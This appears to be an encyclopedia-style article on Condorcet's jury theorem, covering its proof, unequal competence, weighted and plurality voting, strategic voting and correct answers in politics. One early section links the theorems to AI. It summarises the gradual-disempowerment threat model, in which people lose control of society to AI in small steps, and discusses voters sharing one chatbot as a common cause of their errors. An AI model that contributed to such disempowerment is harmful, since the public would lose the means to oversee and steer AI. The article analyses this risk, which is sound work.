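# Jury theorems and the conditions under which groups decide well

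## What jury theorems say and why they are asked about AI

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how often a group that votes reaches the right answer, compared with a smaller group or one person deciding alone. The standard example is a trial in which twelve jurors hear the evidence and vote guilty or not guilty. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, so one verdict is right, but no juror can be certain which. A jury theorem gives conditions under which the twelve jurors are more likely to reach the right verdict than three jurors or a judge alone.

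The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794) stated the first jury theorem in 1785. If each juror is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors reach their judgments separately, then the majority is right more often than any single juror. Its chance of being right grows as jurors join, and a large enough jury is almost certain to be right, even if each juror is right in only 51 cases out of 100.

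Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists five conditions for the original result: the voters are equally good at the task, each is more likely to be right than wrong, no voter is influenced by another or by any outside source, everyone picks exactly one option, and there are exactly two options. Karge adds that these idealized assumptions rarely hold in practice. Much of the later research is about how far the result holds when one of them fails. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann keep the claim that larger groups do better, but want to drop the claim that huge groups are practically infallible, because shared evidence sometimes misleads nearly all voters at once.

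### The basic terms

The *correct answer* is the option that is right by a standard fixed before the vote and independent of it. In a trial, whether the defendant committed the act is a fact that the jury's vote cannot change. A family voting on which film to watch may have no such standard, in which case their vote decides what they watch but cannot be right or wrong. Jury theorems apply only where a correct answer exists, and philosophers dispute how many political decisions have one.

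*Competence* is the probability that a voter picks the correct answer on a stated kind of question. A juror with a competence of 0.6 reaches the correct verdict in six cases out of ten, on average. The kind of question must be stated because the same juror may be right in most criminal trials and wrong in most trials where a witness seems sincere but is lying. A voter who guesses blindly between two options has a competence of 0.5, and anything lower is *below-chance competence*. If voters are below chance, Condorcet's result reverses and a larger group does worse.

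*Majority accuracy* is the probability that the majority picks the correct answer. If we toss three of the weighted coins, all three land on the correct verdict with probability 0.216, and exactly two do with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single coin.

That sum assumes *independence*, which means that whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is right. Coin tosses are independent in this way. Suppose, though, that two students copy their notes from the same book and then take the same true-or-false test without communicating. The book has a wrong date in it, and both students get that question wrong. Anyone who learns that one student missed the question has good reason to expect that the other did too. Their answers show *correlation*, meaning that the two tend to be right together and wrong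 together.

The book is a *common cause*, which is anything that influences several votes at once. Because of common causes, a secret ballot does not secure independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the belief that it does as a tempting mistake. Secrecy stops one vote from affecting another, but the voters may still have heard the same witness or grown up with the same assumptions. In the extreme case, where twelve jurors all take their verdict from one source, the majority is exactly as accurate as that source.

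Correlation does not have to make anyone worse at the test. If the book is good, both students score higher than they would have without it, but they lose the chance for one student's knowledge to make up for the other's error.

### Being right and having authority

Whether a collective decision is likely to be right is a separate question from whether the group made it in a way that gives it authority over the people it binds. *Procedural legitimacy* is a right to rule that comes from how people make a decision, whatever the decision's quality. A jury can have it even when its verdict is wrong. In many legal systems an acquittal stands even if it later turns out that the defendant did it, because a properly constituted jury reached it by the proper steps. A detective who is right about nine suspects in ten lacks this legitimacy and has no power to sentence any of them.

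Jury theorems concern only how likely a group is to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the view of democracy behind them as the view that voting exists to "track the truth", and contrast it with the view that voting exists to represent people's opinions or preferences fairly. So a jury theorem cannot by itself give a majority the right to rule, and a majority does not lose that right just because its voters violate Condorcet's conditions.

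Accuracy can also be an argument against majority rule. If the people who join a group are much less competent than those already in it, majority accuracy may fall as the group grows, and a few well-informed people may do better than the whole public. Rule by those judged more knowledgeable is called *epistocracy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but still rejects epistocracy. He argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the competent people are, so those excluded could fairly object to being ruled by the rest.

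### From Condorcet to theories of democracy

Swetz and Barnett consider Condorcet's *Essai sur L'Application de L'Analyse à la Probabilité des Décisions* a pioneering use of probability theory on social questions. Few people read it in the nineteenth century, and those who commented on it tended to find its arguments obscure. In 1906 the English scientist Francis Galton, who did not draw on Condorcet's theorem, came across a weight-judging competition at a cattle fair and found that the middle guess at the weight of an ox was remarkably accurate. The economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958 and introduced the theorem to political scientists, though he rejected the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. Brian Barry affirmed the theorem's importance in 1965, perhaps the first political theorist of the century to do so, but John Rawls doubted in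 1971 that votes could be independent enough for it to apply. The name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" seems to date from a 1975 article by Bernard Grofman. Since then Robert Goodin, Christian List and Hélène Landemore, among others, have made jury theorems central to the argument that democracy deserves support because it tends to decide well. Estlund thinks the theorem "too shaky a basis" for that argument because he rejects its assumption about competence, and Henry Richardson rejects its assumption of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that such objections are often much weaker against later versions of the theorem, which rest on different premises.

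The most familiar case for pooling guesses is Galton's contest, in which competitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered. The median, or middle guess when all are ranked by size, came within 0.8 percent of the actual weight, far closer than individual guesses typically were. The median is more closely tied to voting than the average, which often replaces it in retellings. Galton pointed out that a majority of the competitors thought any other figure too low or too high, so the median is the one guess no majority would reject.

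The competitors named a number, whereas jurors choose between two verdicts, but the mechanism is similar. Some people guessed too high and others too low, and their errors offset one another in the middle of the ranking. If guesses are independent and no guesser leans systematically high or low, their average approaches the true weight as the number of guesses grows. If the fair had put up a sign with a wrong estimate, many guesses would have shifted in the same direction, and the middle guess would have shifted with them. This one contest over an ox's weight shows that a crowd can estimate well, but it doesn't show how often crowds do.

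### Why the theorems come up in discussions of AI

One reason to ask what jury theorems imply about AI comes from work on *gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people could lose control of their societies in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two ways in which economies and states stay in line with what people want. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human work and thought, which ties their interests to those of ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

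Their argument is about power and incentives, and connecting it to jury theorems takes one more step. Even if every citizen controlled an AI assistant that served her faithfully, citizens would still have to decide together on questions that none of them could settle alone, such as how to tax AI companies or which public offices to hand over to AI systems. Each assistant would help its owner act on her own judgment, but whether the majority judged correctly would depend on how competent the voters were and how much their errors coincided.

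People disagree about how much danger remains in that imagined world. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor expects research on *corrigible* AI, meaning systems that act as part of a larger agent and do not pursue ends of their own, to address the problem fairly directly. Another agrees but points out that the researchers behind the disempowerment argument do not, and he finds it hard to tell why. They may doubt that everybody would get such an assistant, or think that people would lose control even if everybody did.

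An optimist might reply that people with good AI assistants could ask them which arrangements would leave the public powerless, and vote against those arrangements. This works if enough people ask, the answers are right, and the people who get them can act together. It also makes the quality of the vote depend on the quality of the answers, so it matters a great deal whether the public consults many different sources or only a few.

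Some voters already take such questions to AI systems. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one voter in seven was open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5 percent had done so. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Many of their voting questions concern how to register or where to vote, and correct answers to those don't make ballots more alike, but advice on whom to vote for can. The New Republic repeats the story of a Baltimore man who had once spent about 20 hours researching a ballot and this time took one hour, with the AI system Claude summarizing every candidate for him. If his neighbors do the same, Claude is a common cause of their votes, as the book was for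 the two students.

A *shared advisor* is a single source, such as an AI system, that many voters consult on the same question. The *reliance rate* is the probability that a voter adopts its answer in place of their own. In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong modeled such an advisor as an "opinion leader" whom each voter copies with some probability. Karge, whose paper builds on their model, warns that correlated errors can erode the majority's advantage or even reverse it.

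Good advice can make a majority less accurate when every voter follows the same advisor. Suppose 101 voters judge independently and are each right 60 percent of the time. Under Condorcet's conditions, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all adopt the answers of an advisor that is right 90 percent of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90 percent because it is now right exactly when the advisor is. This comparison overstates the accuracy of the unaided majority, since people who read the same newspapers do not judge independently. If that majority had been right only 80 percent of the time, the same advisor would have improved it.

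A single system may also narrow what people consider without telling them anything false. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an accurate language model can still keep presenting the same few standard answers to a question that has many valid ones. That may be harmless for one reader, but if a whole electorate asks the model, the options it leaves out could drop from view for most people at once. This loss differs from a shared error, and a theorem about two options, one of them correct, does not capture it.

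A person can guard against one AI system's errors by consulting several and going with the majority, as a jury might. Computer scientists do something similar when they have several programs classify the same medical image and vote on the result. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated how often a panel of independent systems would be right and how often its members would disagree. With 20 systems that are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, yet at least two systems disagree with the majority in about 61 percent of cases. A user who takes such a split as a sign that the panel has failed will often be mistaken.

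Sasahara and colleagues use independence as a baseline but say that real AI advisers are rarely independent. Systems that make similar mistakes will agree more often than independent ones, and will more often be unanimously wrong. The user sees only the verdicts, and so cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

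## Condorcet's theorem, its proof and its extensions

The formal version of Condorcet's theorem assumes that a group of n members chooses between two options by majority vote, with n odd to avoid ties. The members vote independently, and each has the same competence p, between one half and 1. Majority accuracy then rises with n and approaches 1 as n goes to infinity.

### Calculating majority accuracy

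The majority is right when the number of correct votes, h, is at least (n + 1)/2. The probability that one particular set of h voters is right and everyone else is wrong is p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h). The binomial coefficient C(n, h) is the number of such sets. In a group of three, C(3, 2) = 3, because there are three ways to choose a pair. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, adds up these probabilities over every winning value of h. With M(n) for majority accuracy, the sum is:

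M(n) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), for h from (n + 1)/2 to n

For three voters who are each correct with probability 0.6, the sum has two terms, 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 and 0.6³ = 0.216. They add up to 0.648, the same result as in the earlier coin example.

Larger groups gain much more. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) calculate that a group of 101 voters, each right with probability 0.6, is right with probability 0.979, which was rounded to 98 percent earlier. The group must be much larger if its voters are only slightly better than a coin toss. When each voter is right with probability 0.51, a group of 1,001 is right with probability 0.737, and a group of 10,001 with probability 0.977.

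### The proof

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Over many independent trials with the same probability of success, the share of successes settles near that probability. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is therefore close to p, and since p exceeds one half, the correct option almost certainly wins.

The same reasoning explains why voters with a 0.51 chance of being right need such large groups. On average, 51 percent of them vote correctly, one percentage point more than half. In a group of 1,001, the share of correct votes typically differs from its average by about 1.6 points (one standard deviation), so chance often gives the wrong option a majority. In a group of 10,001, it typically differs by only half a point.

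Mathematicians already knew the law of large numbers in Condorcet's day. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) therefore credits him with the other half of the theorem, the rise with group size, which is harder to prove. Grossi's proof adds voters two at a time. Two newcomers change the result in only two situations:

- The correct side was one vote short, and both newcomers vote correctly. This turns a wrong decision into a right one.
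- The correct side was one vote ahead, and both newcomers vote wrongly. This turns a right decision into a wrong one.

Suppose (n + 1)/2 of the original n voters were wrong and (n − 1)/2 were right. The probability of this is C(n, (n + 1)/2) × p^((n − 1)/2) × (1 − p)^((n + 1)/2). Both newcomers are right with probability p². Multiplying the two and collecting terms gives p × K, where K stands for C(n, (n + 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2). The same steps for the second situation give (1 − p) × K. The group gains the first amount and loses the second, so

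M(n + 2) = M(n) + (2p − 1) × K

The factor 2p − 1 is positive whenever p is above one half, so every added pair makes the majority more accurate. Below one half the factor is negative, so the result reverses. For a single voter at 0.6, K is 0.24 and the gain is 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, which raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.648. The next two pairs add about 0.035 and 0.028. Each pair adds less than the one before because close votes, the only ones that two people can overturn, become rarer as the group grows.

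Pairs matter here. If a fourth voter joins three and a coin toss settles any tie, accuracy stays at exactly 0.648.

### When some voters are better than others

People in real groups differ in competence, so adding voters can make a group less accurate. Suppose an expert with competence 0.9 has been deciding alone, and two voters with competence 0.6 join her. Under majority rule, the group is right if she is right and at least one of them agrees, which has probability 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756. It is also right if she is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. The group's total probability of being right is therefore 0.792, lower than the expert's 0.9 alone.

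If more voters with competence 0.6 join, accuracy first falls a little further, to 0.786 with four of them, and then recovers. The group does not beat the expert alone until 32 have joined her. After that, its accuracy keeps rising and approaches 1. In this example, unequal competence does not change the limit, but a larger group is not always more accurate than a smaller one.

Majority accuracy can also fail to approach 1 as the group grows, even when every voter's competence is above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a result by Jacob Paroush (1998) in which each added voter is less competent than the last. If competence falls toward one half quickly enough, majority accuracy does too. Paroush shows that accuracy again approaches 1 if everyone's competence exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount, however small.

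A weaker condition is also enough, namely that the average competence of the group settles at a value above one half as the group grows. Some members may then be worse than chance, as long as others make up for them. The proof again uses the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles near the average competence. The result does not cover small groups. For example, one voter who is always right and two who are each right 26 percent of the time have an average competence of about 0.51, but their majority is right only 45 percent of the time.

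*More, better or different?* (2024) reviews a theorem that a jury whose members differ in competence is more accurate than an equally competent jury of the same size and average. The theorem holds when the average is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n) for n voters, which is two thirds for three voters. The expert and her two colleagues average 0.7, and their accuracy of 0.792 is slightly better than the 0.784 that three voters at 0.7 achieve. The theorem compares the mixed group only with a uniform one, and the expert was still more accurate alone.

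The examples above keep the old members and add weaker ones. Daniel Berend and Luba Sapir (2005) instead draw the whole group at random from a large pool in which everyone is more likely than not to be right. A larger group is then no weaker on average than a smaller one, and majority accuracy rises steadily with size again. A jury that a court selects by lot resembles this model, while a committee that has already appointed the best available specialist resembles the earlier examples.

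### Weighted votes

A group that knows how competent its members are can give the better ones more weight. When voters share a goal but differ in ability, vote independently, and consider two options that are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the most accurate rule gives each voter a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's probability of being correct. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, both give this rule.

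The ratio p/(1 − p) is a voter's odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 for the expert and 1.5 to 1 for a voter at 0.6. Someone who starts with no view and hears the expert vote for an option should think it nine times as likely to be correct as the other. Each opposing vote from a voter at 0.6 divides those odds by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, as in a vote count.

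In natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 2.20 and that of a voter who is right with probability 0.6 is 0.41. Five such voters have a combined weight of 2.03, which is not enough to overrule her, but six have 2.43 and outweigh her if they all disagree with her. In larger groups, the voters against her must outnumber those who agree with her by at least six, so twenty voters would have to split at least 13 to 7 against her.

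With only two colleagues, the best rule is to ignore them and follow the expert, which keeps accuracy at 0.9. With six, the best rule is to overrule her only when all six disagree with her, and accuracy rises to just 0.901.

A simple majority is the best rule when everyone is equally competent, since everyone's vote then has the same weight. It can also be best when competence differs somewhat. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact conditions under which it is. In a group of three, simple majority is best if no member's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. If two members each have a competence of 0.6, it therefore remains best until the third member's competence passes about 0.69.

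The weights are only as accurate as the estimates of competence used to calculate them. If the supposed expert is right only 60 percent of the time, like the other two voters, a group of three that always follows her is also right 60 percent of the time, whereas a simple majority vote would be right 64.8 percent of the time. The formula is therefore easier to apply to a panel of doctors with long records of diagnoses than to an electorate, where nobody has a comparable record for each voter.

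### More than two options

Many decisions involve three or more options, and an average voter may then be right less than half the time. List and Goodin showed that a group can still decide well under *plurality voting*, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. They assume that people vote independently and that all voters have the same probability of choosing a given option. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the group grows.

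Suppose each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong options with probability 0.3. In a large group, about 40 percent vote for the correct option and about 30 percent for each wrong one, so the correct option wins even though most voters are wrong. List and Goodin calculated how quickly the probability of this result rises with the number of voters, counting a tie for first place as a failure.

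| Probability of a vote for each option (correct one first) | 11 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.358 | 0.407 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.812 | 0.980 |

Voters in the last row are right only 30 percent of the time, yet a group of 301 almost always picks the correct option. Such a group does much better than one whose voters are right 51 percent of the time on a two-option question, because the errors are spread over four wrong answers, none of which gets nearly as many votes as the correct one. In the second row, voters favor the correct option by only one percentage point. Groups of 301 do badly there, and even a group of 1,001 picks the correct option with a probability of only 0.489.

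*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that if voters are more likely to choose one particular wrong option than the correct one, the probability that the correct option wins falls to 0 as the group grows. Having ten options instead of two therefore does not make the group more reliable if most of the mistakes fall on the same wrong answer.

Plurality voting uses only each voter's first choice. List and Goodin also tested rules that use full rankings, such as the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it, and the Coombs system, which repeatedly removes the option that the largest number of voters rank last. They conclude that all the standard rules select the correct option almost equally well, so a society can choose among them on grounds of fairness.

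This is right for large groups and clear differences, but less so for small ones. With 51 voters and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, plurality voting picks the correct option with probability 0.666 and the Coombs system with probability 0.775. List and Goodin also had to assume how first-choice probabilities translate into full rankings, and a different assumption could change the gap.

For very large groups, the choice of rule matters even less. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) extends the jury theorem to a wide class of rules for any fixed number of options. Roughly, the rule must treat voters and options evenhandedly, and an extra vote for an option must never hurt it. Under any such rule, if voters lean modestly toward one option, it wins with high probability, and the lean required shrinks as the group grows.

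### Voting against one's own belief

All these results assume that people vote for the option they believe is correct. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks argued in 1996 that a rational voter may not do so, even if everyone in the group wants only the correct decision. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed the argument over the following years.

Dietrich and Spiekermann use a jury of eleven that decides by majority to explain why a juror might vote against her own belief. One juror thinks the defendant is guilty. Her vote changes the verdict only if the other ten split five to five, so she should vote as if they had. But if five of her colleagues think the defendant is innocent, the case for guilt is weaker than she thought, and perhaps too weak for a conviction, so she may vote to acquit.

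The strength of the argument depends on the numbers. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Each juror gets the impression of guilt with probability 0.8 when the defendant is guilty, and the impression of innocence with probability 0.6 when he is innocent. The jurors are competent in both kinds of case, but guilt is easier to recognize. A juror with only an impression of guilt to go on should think guilt twice as likely as innocence, because that impression has probability 0.8 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 if he is innocent.

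Now suppose the other ten are evenly split. If the defendant were guilty, about eight of them should have had the impression of guilt, and if he were innocent, about four. A five-to-five split is 7.6 times as probable if he is innocent as if he is guilty. Combining this with her own impression, she should put the probability of guilt at only 0.21.

The puzzle would not arise if jurors were equally good at recognizing guilt and innocence and cared equally about both kinds of error. A juror would then learn nothing from an even split among the others, and she would vote according to her own impression.

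If every juror in the example reasons this way, all eleven vote to acquit, even when all eleven think the defendant guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this outcome undermines the reasoning that led to it. The juror could learn something from a five-to-five split only because she assumed that her colleagues were voting honestly. Once they all vote to acquit whatever they think, she can learn nothing from their votes.

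Changing the voting rule can make honest voting rational again. Suppose the same jury needs seven votes to convict. A juror's vote now matters when six of the others vote to convict and four to acquit. That split slightly favors innocence, but so weakly that her own impression of guilt would outweigh it, so she does best to vote as she believes. Requiring seven votes instead of six also raises the jury's accuracy under honest voting from about 87 percent to about 93 percent.

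Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that strategic voting makes unanimous verdicts inferior to those reached under less strict rules, even though requiring unanimity is meant to protect the innocent. If conviction requires every vote, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately has doubts may therefore conclude that the others can't all be wrong, and vote to convict.

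Critics doubt that many people vote like this. Some voters may be unable or unwilling to follow such hard reasoning. Jurors also talk before they vote, and once they have shared what they know, each has less reason to infer what the others know from an imagined split in their votes. People may also want to vote honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the most interesting reply, because in a large group even a weak wish to be honest outweighs the tiny chance of changing the result.

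The last reply is stronger for elections than for juries. If 101 voters are each right with probability 0.6, a given voter will find the other hundred evenly split about one time in a hundred, and in a national election a single vote almost never decides the result. In the jury of eleven, if the defendant is innocent and everyone votes honestly, the other ten split evenly one time in five. A juror's vote there decides the verdict often enough that a mild preference for honesty may not settle how she votes.

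## Whether political questions have a correct answer

Jury theorems assume that one option is correct before anyone votes. Every calculation so far has given voters a probability of being right, which cannot exist if nothing could make a vote right or wrong. Condorcet made this assumption openly. Owen, Grofman and Feld explain in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* that he imagined an ideal ranking of the alternatives from best to worst, and thought an assembly's task was to pick the best one available.

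According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard of correctness must not depend on who votes, how many vote, what they discuss beforehand or how they combine their votes. If "correct" just means "whatever this majority chooses", the majority is always right by definition, and a theorem about its accuracy would be trivial.

Assuming that political questions have correct answers does not commit users of jury theorems to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks about them, though some critics think it does. Constructivists, who believe that people make moral facts, for instance by agreeing on principles, can also use the theorems, as long as the society settled its principles before the vote. For example, if a country has already committed itself to equal access to schools, a later vote on school fees can be wrong by that standard.

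In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) assumes even less. By moral truth he means only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Few people believe that nothing is just or unjust, so few can reject moral truth in this sense. But someone can accept that discrimination is unjust and still doubt that there is one correct rate of income tax.

A question may have a correct answer that nobody ever finds, as with an unsolved crime. Jury theorems allow for this, but a jury of any size can still be wrong when the evidence is inconclusive.

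### Logical, empirical and evaluative questions

Logicians who vote on whether an argument is valid are answering a logical question. A panel that predicts the average global temperature in 2100 is answering an empirical one, which depends on how the world turns out. A parliament that decides whether to spend more on health care is answering a partly evaluative question, because the answer also depends on what is worth having and what people owe each other.

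Critics of jury theorems mostly object to applying them to evaluative questions. Competence is easy to measure when someone has an answer key. In *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, Miller (1996) analyzed 127 multiple-choice tests he had given his undergraduates over about twenty years. The average student answered 62 percent of the questions correctly. An imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer would have scored 87 percent and beaten the class average on every test. The best real student did better, averaging 92 percent. A critic can accept these results and still object that nobody has an answer key for evaluative questions, such as how large the health budget should be.

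Political decisions usually mix these kinds of question. Suppose a parliament is voting on whether to halt the training of AI models above a certain size for one year. Part of the decision is factual:

- what such models can do, for example whether they could help someone shut down a power grid
- whether developers would obey, or move their training abroad
- whether a year would be long enough for researchers to make the models safer

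The factual questions in a political decision have correct answers, although some concern a future that nobody can observe in advance. The rest of the decision is about values, such as how large a risk of disaster to accept in exchange for earlier medical discoveries. Because of this, two members of a group could agree on every fact and still vote differently.

The parliament could vote on the whole question at once or on its parts, and the two methods can give opposite results. Here three members each support a halt only if they answer yes to both parts:

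| | Would a halt prevent serious harm? | Would preventing that harm be worth the cost? | Should we halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two out of three people think a halt would prevent serious harm, and two out of three think that would be worth the cost, but only one wants a halt.

Whether a group votes on the conclusion or on its parts matters more in larger groups. Suppose each of 101 members has a 0.6 probability of being right on each part, all these judgments are independent, and the correct answer to both parts is yes. A member reaches the correct conclusion only by getting both parts right, which has probability 0.36, so a vote on the conclusion produces a correct majority less than 1 percent of the time. If the members vote on each part instead, the majority is right on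 both about 96 percent of the time.

Even so, voting on the parts is not always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the better method depends, roughly, on whether people judge the parts or the conclusion more competently. A doctor, for example, may recognize that a patient is sick without judging any single symptom reliably. Voting on the parts also treats the question about values as having a correct answer, which the critics deny.

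### Votes as preferences

Miller restates in general terms Duncan Black's objection that elections have no correct outcome. On this view, politics reconciles conflicting preferences, values and interests, so neither a citizen's vote nor the result can be correct or incorrect. If a halt would eliminate an engineer's job and protect an illustrator's, the engineer may vote against it and the illustrator for it without either making a mistake.

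Political economists often model elections by giving each voter an ideal policy somewhere between left and right. In these models, as the economist McMurray describes them, candidates move toward the center to win, and the result is good because the compromise leaves voters closer to what they want. He contrasts this with Condorcet's older model, in which one policy is better for everybody and voters try to identify it. The philosopher Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, sides with Condorcet but claims only that some ballots serve to identify the proposal that would best promote the public good.

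Hawthorne's claim is modest enough that Black's objection does not refute it. Suppose a woman supports the halt because she believes the models are dangerous. If learning that they were safe would change her vote, she is making a judgment, which can be wrong, but if she would vote the same way whatever she learned, she is expressing a preference. Most electorates contain both kinds of voter, so a vote count combines answers to two different questions.

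It's also often unclear what question voters are being asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a more serious problem in politics than the lack of a standard of correctness. In a presidential election, the question might be which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and these could have different correct answers.

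Opinion polls have the same weakness. Ellenberg (2018) imagines two headlines based on one poll about Barack Obama's health care law. One reports that a majority of Americans oppose the law, and the other that a majority want to preserve or strengthen it. Both are true because the law's opponents include people who think it does not go far enough. Similarly, a majority against a government's policy on AI training could include people who want a halt and people who want no rules at all, so its opposition would not show what the government should do instead.

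For questions that seem to have no correct answer, Shapley and Grofman suggest defining the correct choice as the one an infinitely large electorate would make by majority vote. A small committee is then right if it chooses what the wider population would have chosen. This standard is independent of the committee, so the theorem applies. A person drawn at random from that population is also more likely than not to side with the majority, so the assumption about competence holds automatically.

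Defining the correct answer as the one most of the public favors works well for a representative panel of citizens, but it cannot show whether the public itself is right. If most people wrongly believe that a kind of model is harmless, allowing it becomes the "correct" choice under this definition, and a larger panel will choose it more reliably.

### When voters judge only their own interest

Another reply to Black is that interests do conflict, but each voter has her own correct answer. *What Should the Voter Know* sets out the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a voter needs to know which of two candidates would produce better results from her own point of view. She can be wrong about that, for example by backing a candidate to save on taxes when the candidate's plan will make her pay more. If every voter knows her own answer, the candidate who is better for most voters wins.

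Goldman's condition is demanding because it requires everyone to know the answer. Miller had shown in 1986 how to weaken it. He defines a voter's true interest as the preference she would have if she were completely informed, and her competence as the probability that she votes in line with it. The result is correct if the side that serves most voters' true interests wins. In 2016 Christian List and Kai Spiekermann connected Goldman's idea to jury theorems in a similar way.

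To see how Miller's version works, let M be the share of voters whose interests lie with the larger side, and let every voter have the same competence p. The larger side receives correct votes from its own members and mistaken votes from the others, so its expected share of the vote is

p × M + (1 − p) × (1 − M)

Suppose a halt would benefit 601 of 1,001 voters, and everyone's competence is 0.6. The expected vote for the halt is about 52 percent, well short of the 60 percent who would benefit, because the larger side has more members who can make mistakes. This is still more than half, so the halt wins about 90 percent of the time, and in larger electorates with the same proportions this probability approaches 1. Small groups do worse. With three voters, two of whom would benefit, the halt wins with probability 0.552, less than the competence of a single voter.

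The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such theorems as conjectured and says they rest on "stylized assumptions". But the limit in this simple case follows from the law of large numbers, because the larger side's expected share is above one half whenever p and M both are.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that both sides are equally competent. Suppose the 60 percent who would benefit from the halt have a competence of 0.55, and the other 40 percent, many of whom work for or invest in AI companies, have a competence of 0.65. The expected vote for the halt is then 47 percent, and in a large electorate it almost certainly loses. Under Miller's general condition, the larger side can expect to win only if its size relative to the other side exceeds the other side's advantage over chance relative to its own. Here the larger side is 1.5 times the size of the other, but the other side's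 advantage over chance is three times as large (0.15 compared with 0.05). Miller concludes that unequal information threatens elections more than widespread ignorance does.

He also tested how much voters' mistakes matter, using surveys of American voters from 1984 and 1988. For each issue he simulated a referendum, in which people voted on it directly, and an election, in which they chose a candidate based on what they believed the candidates' positions were. Many people were wrong about those positions, but the two results differed little. This is good evidence that voters collectively can find the candidate who shares their views. It is weaker evidence that they can find the one who serves their interests, since people's views on an issue may not match what would be good for them.

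Own-interest theorems also leave out how much each person has at stake. Suppose a halt would make 600 people slightly better off but cause 400 to lose their homes. If the correct outcome is the one that benefits most voters, the halt is correct. An alternative standard adds up everyone's gains and losses, so that a large loss counts for more than a small gain. The halt would then probably be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a 2016 theorem by Marcus Pivato, about decisions that come close to maximizing total welfare, can serve as a jury theorem for this standard. But a yes-or-no ballot doesn't record the size of a loss, so a simple majority vote may still pick the wrong option by that standard.

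In these versions, the correct answer also depends on who can vote. If a country lowers its voting age, most voters may benefit from a different policy, even though nobody's interests have changed. People who cannot vote do not count, including children and foreigners whom the AI models might harm. Condorcet's original version can take them into account, because a voter looking for the best policy can consider its effects on everyone.

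### Very specific propositions

Even when a question clearly has a correct answer, the choice of options can make that answer hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a climate panel that must decide whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees Celsius. It may be easy to tell that temperature will rise, but evidence for a rise of 2.3 degrees usually fits 2.2 or 2.4 nearly as well. So even if the true figure is 2.3, most careful experts will vote no.

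Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the temperature rise is 2.3 degrees. When it is, each expert recognizes it with probability 0.2, and when it isn't, each correctly says no with probability 0.95. On average, an expert is right about 91 percent of the time. But if the rise is 2.3 degrees, the majority of a panel of eleven experts who err independently is right only about 1 percent of the time. The high average competence is also misleading because someone who knew nothing about the climate and always said no would be right 95 percent of the time.

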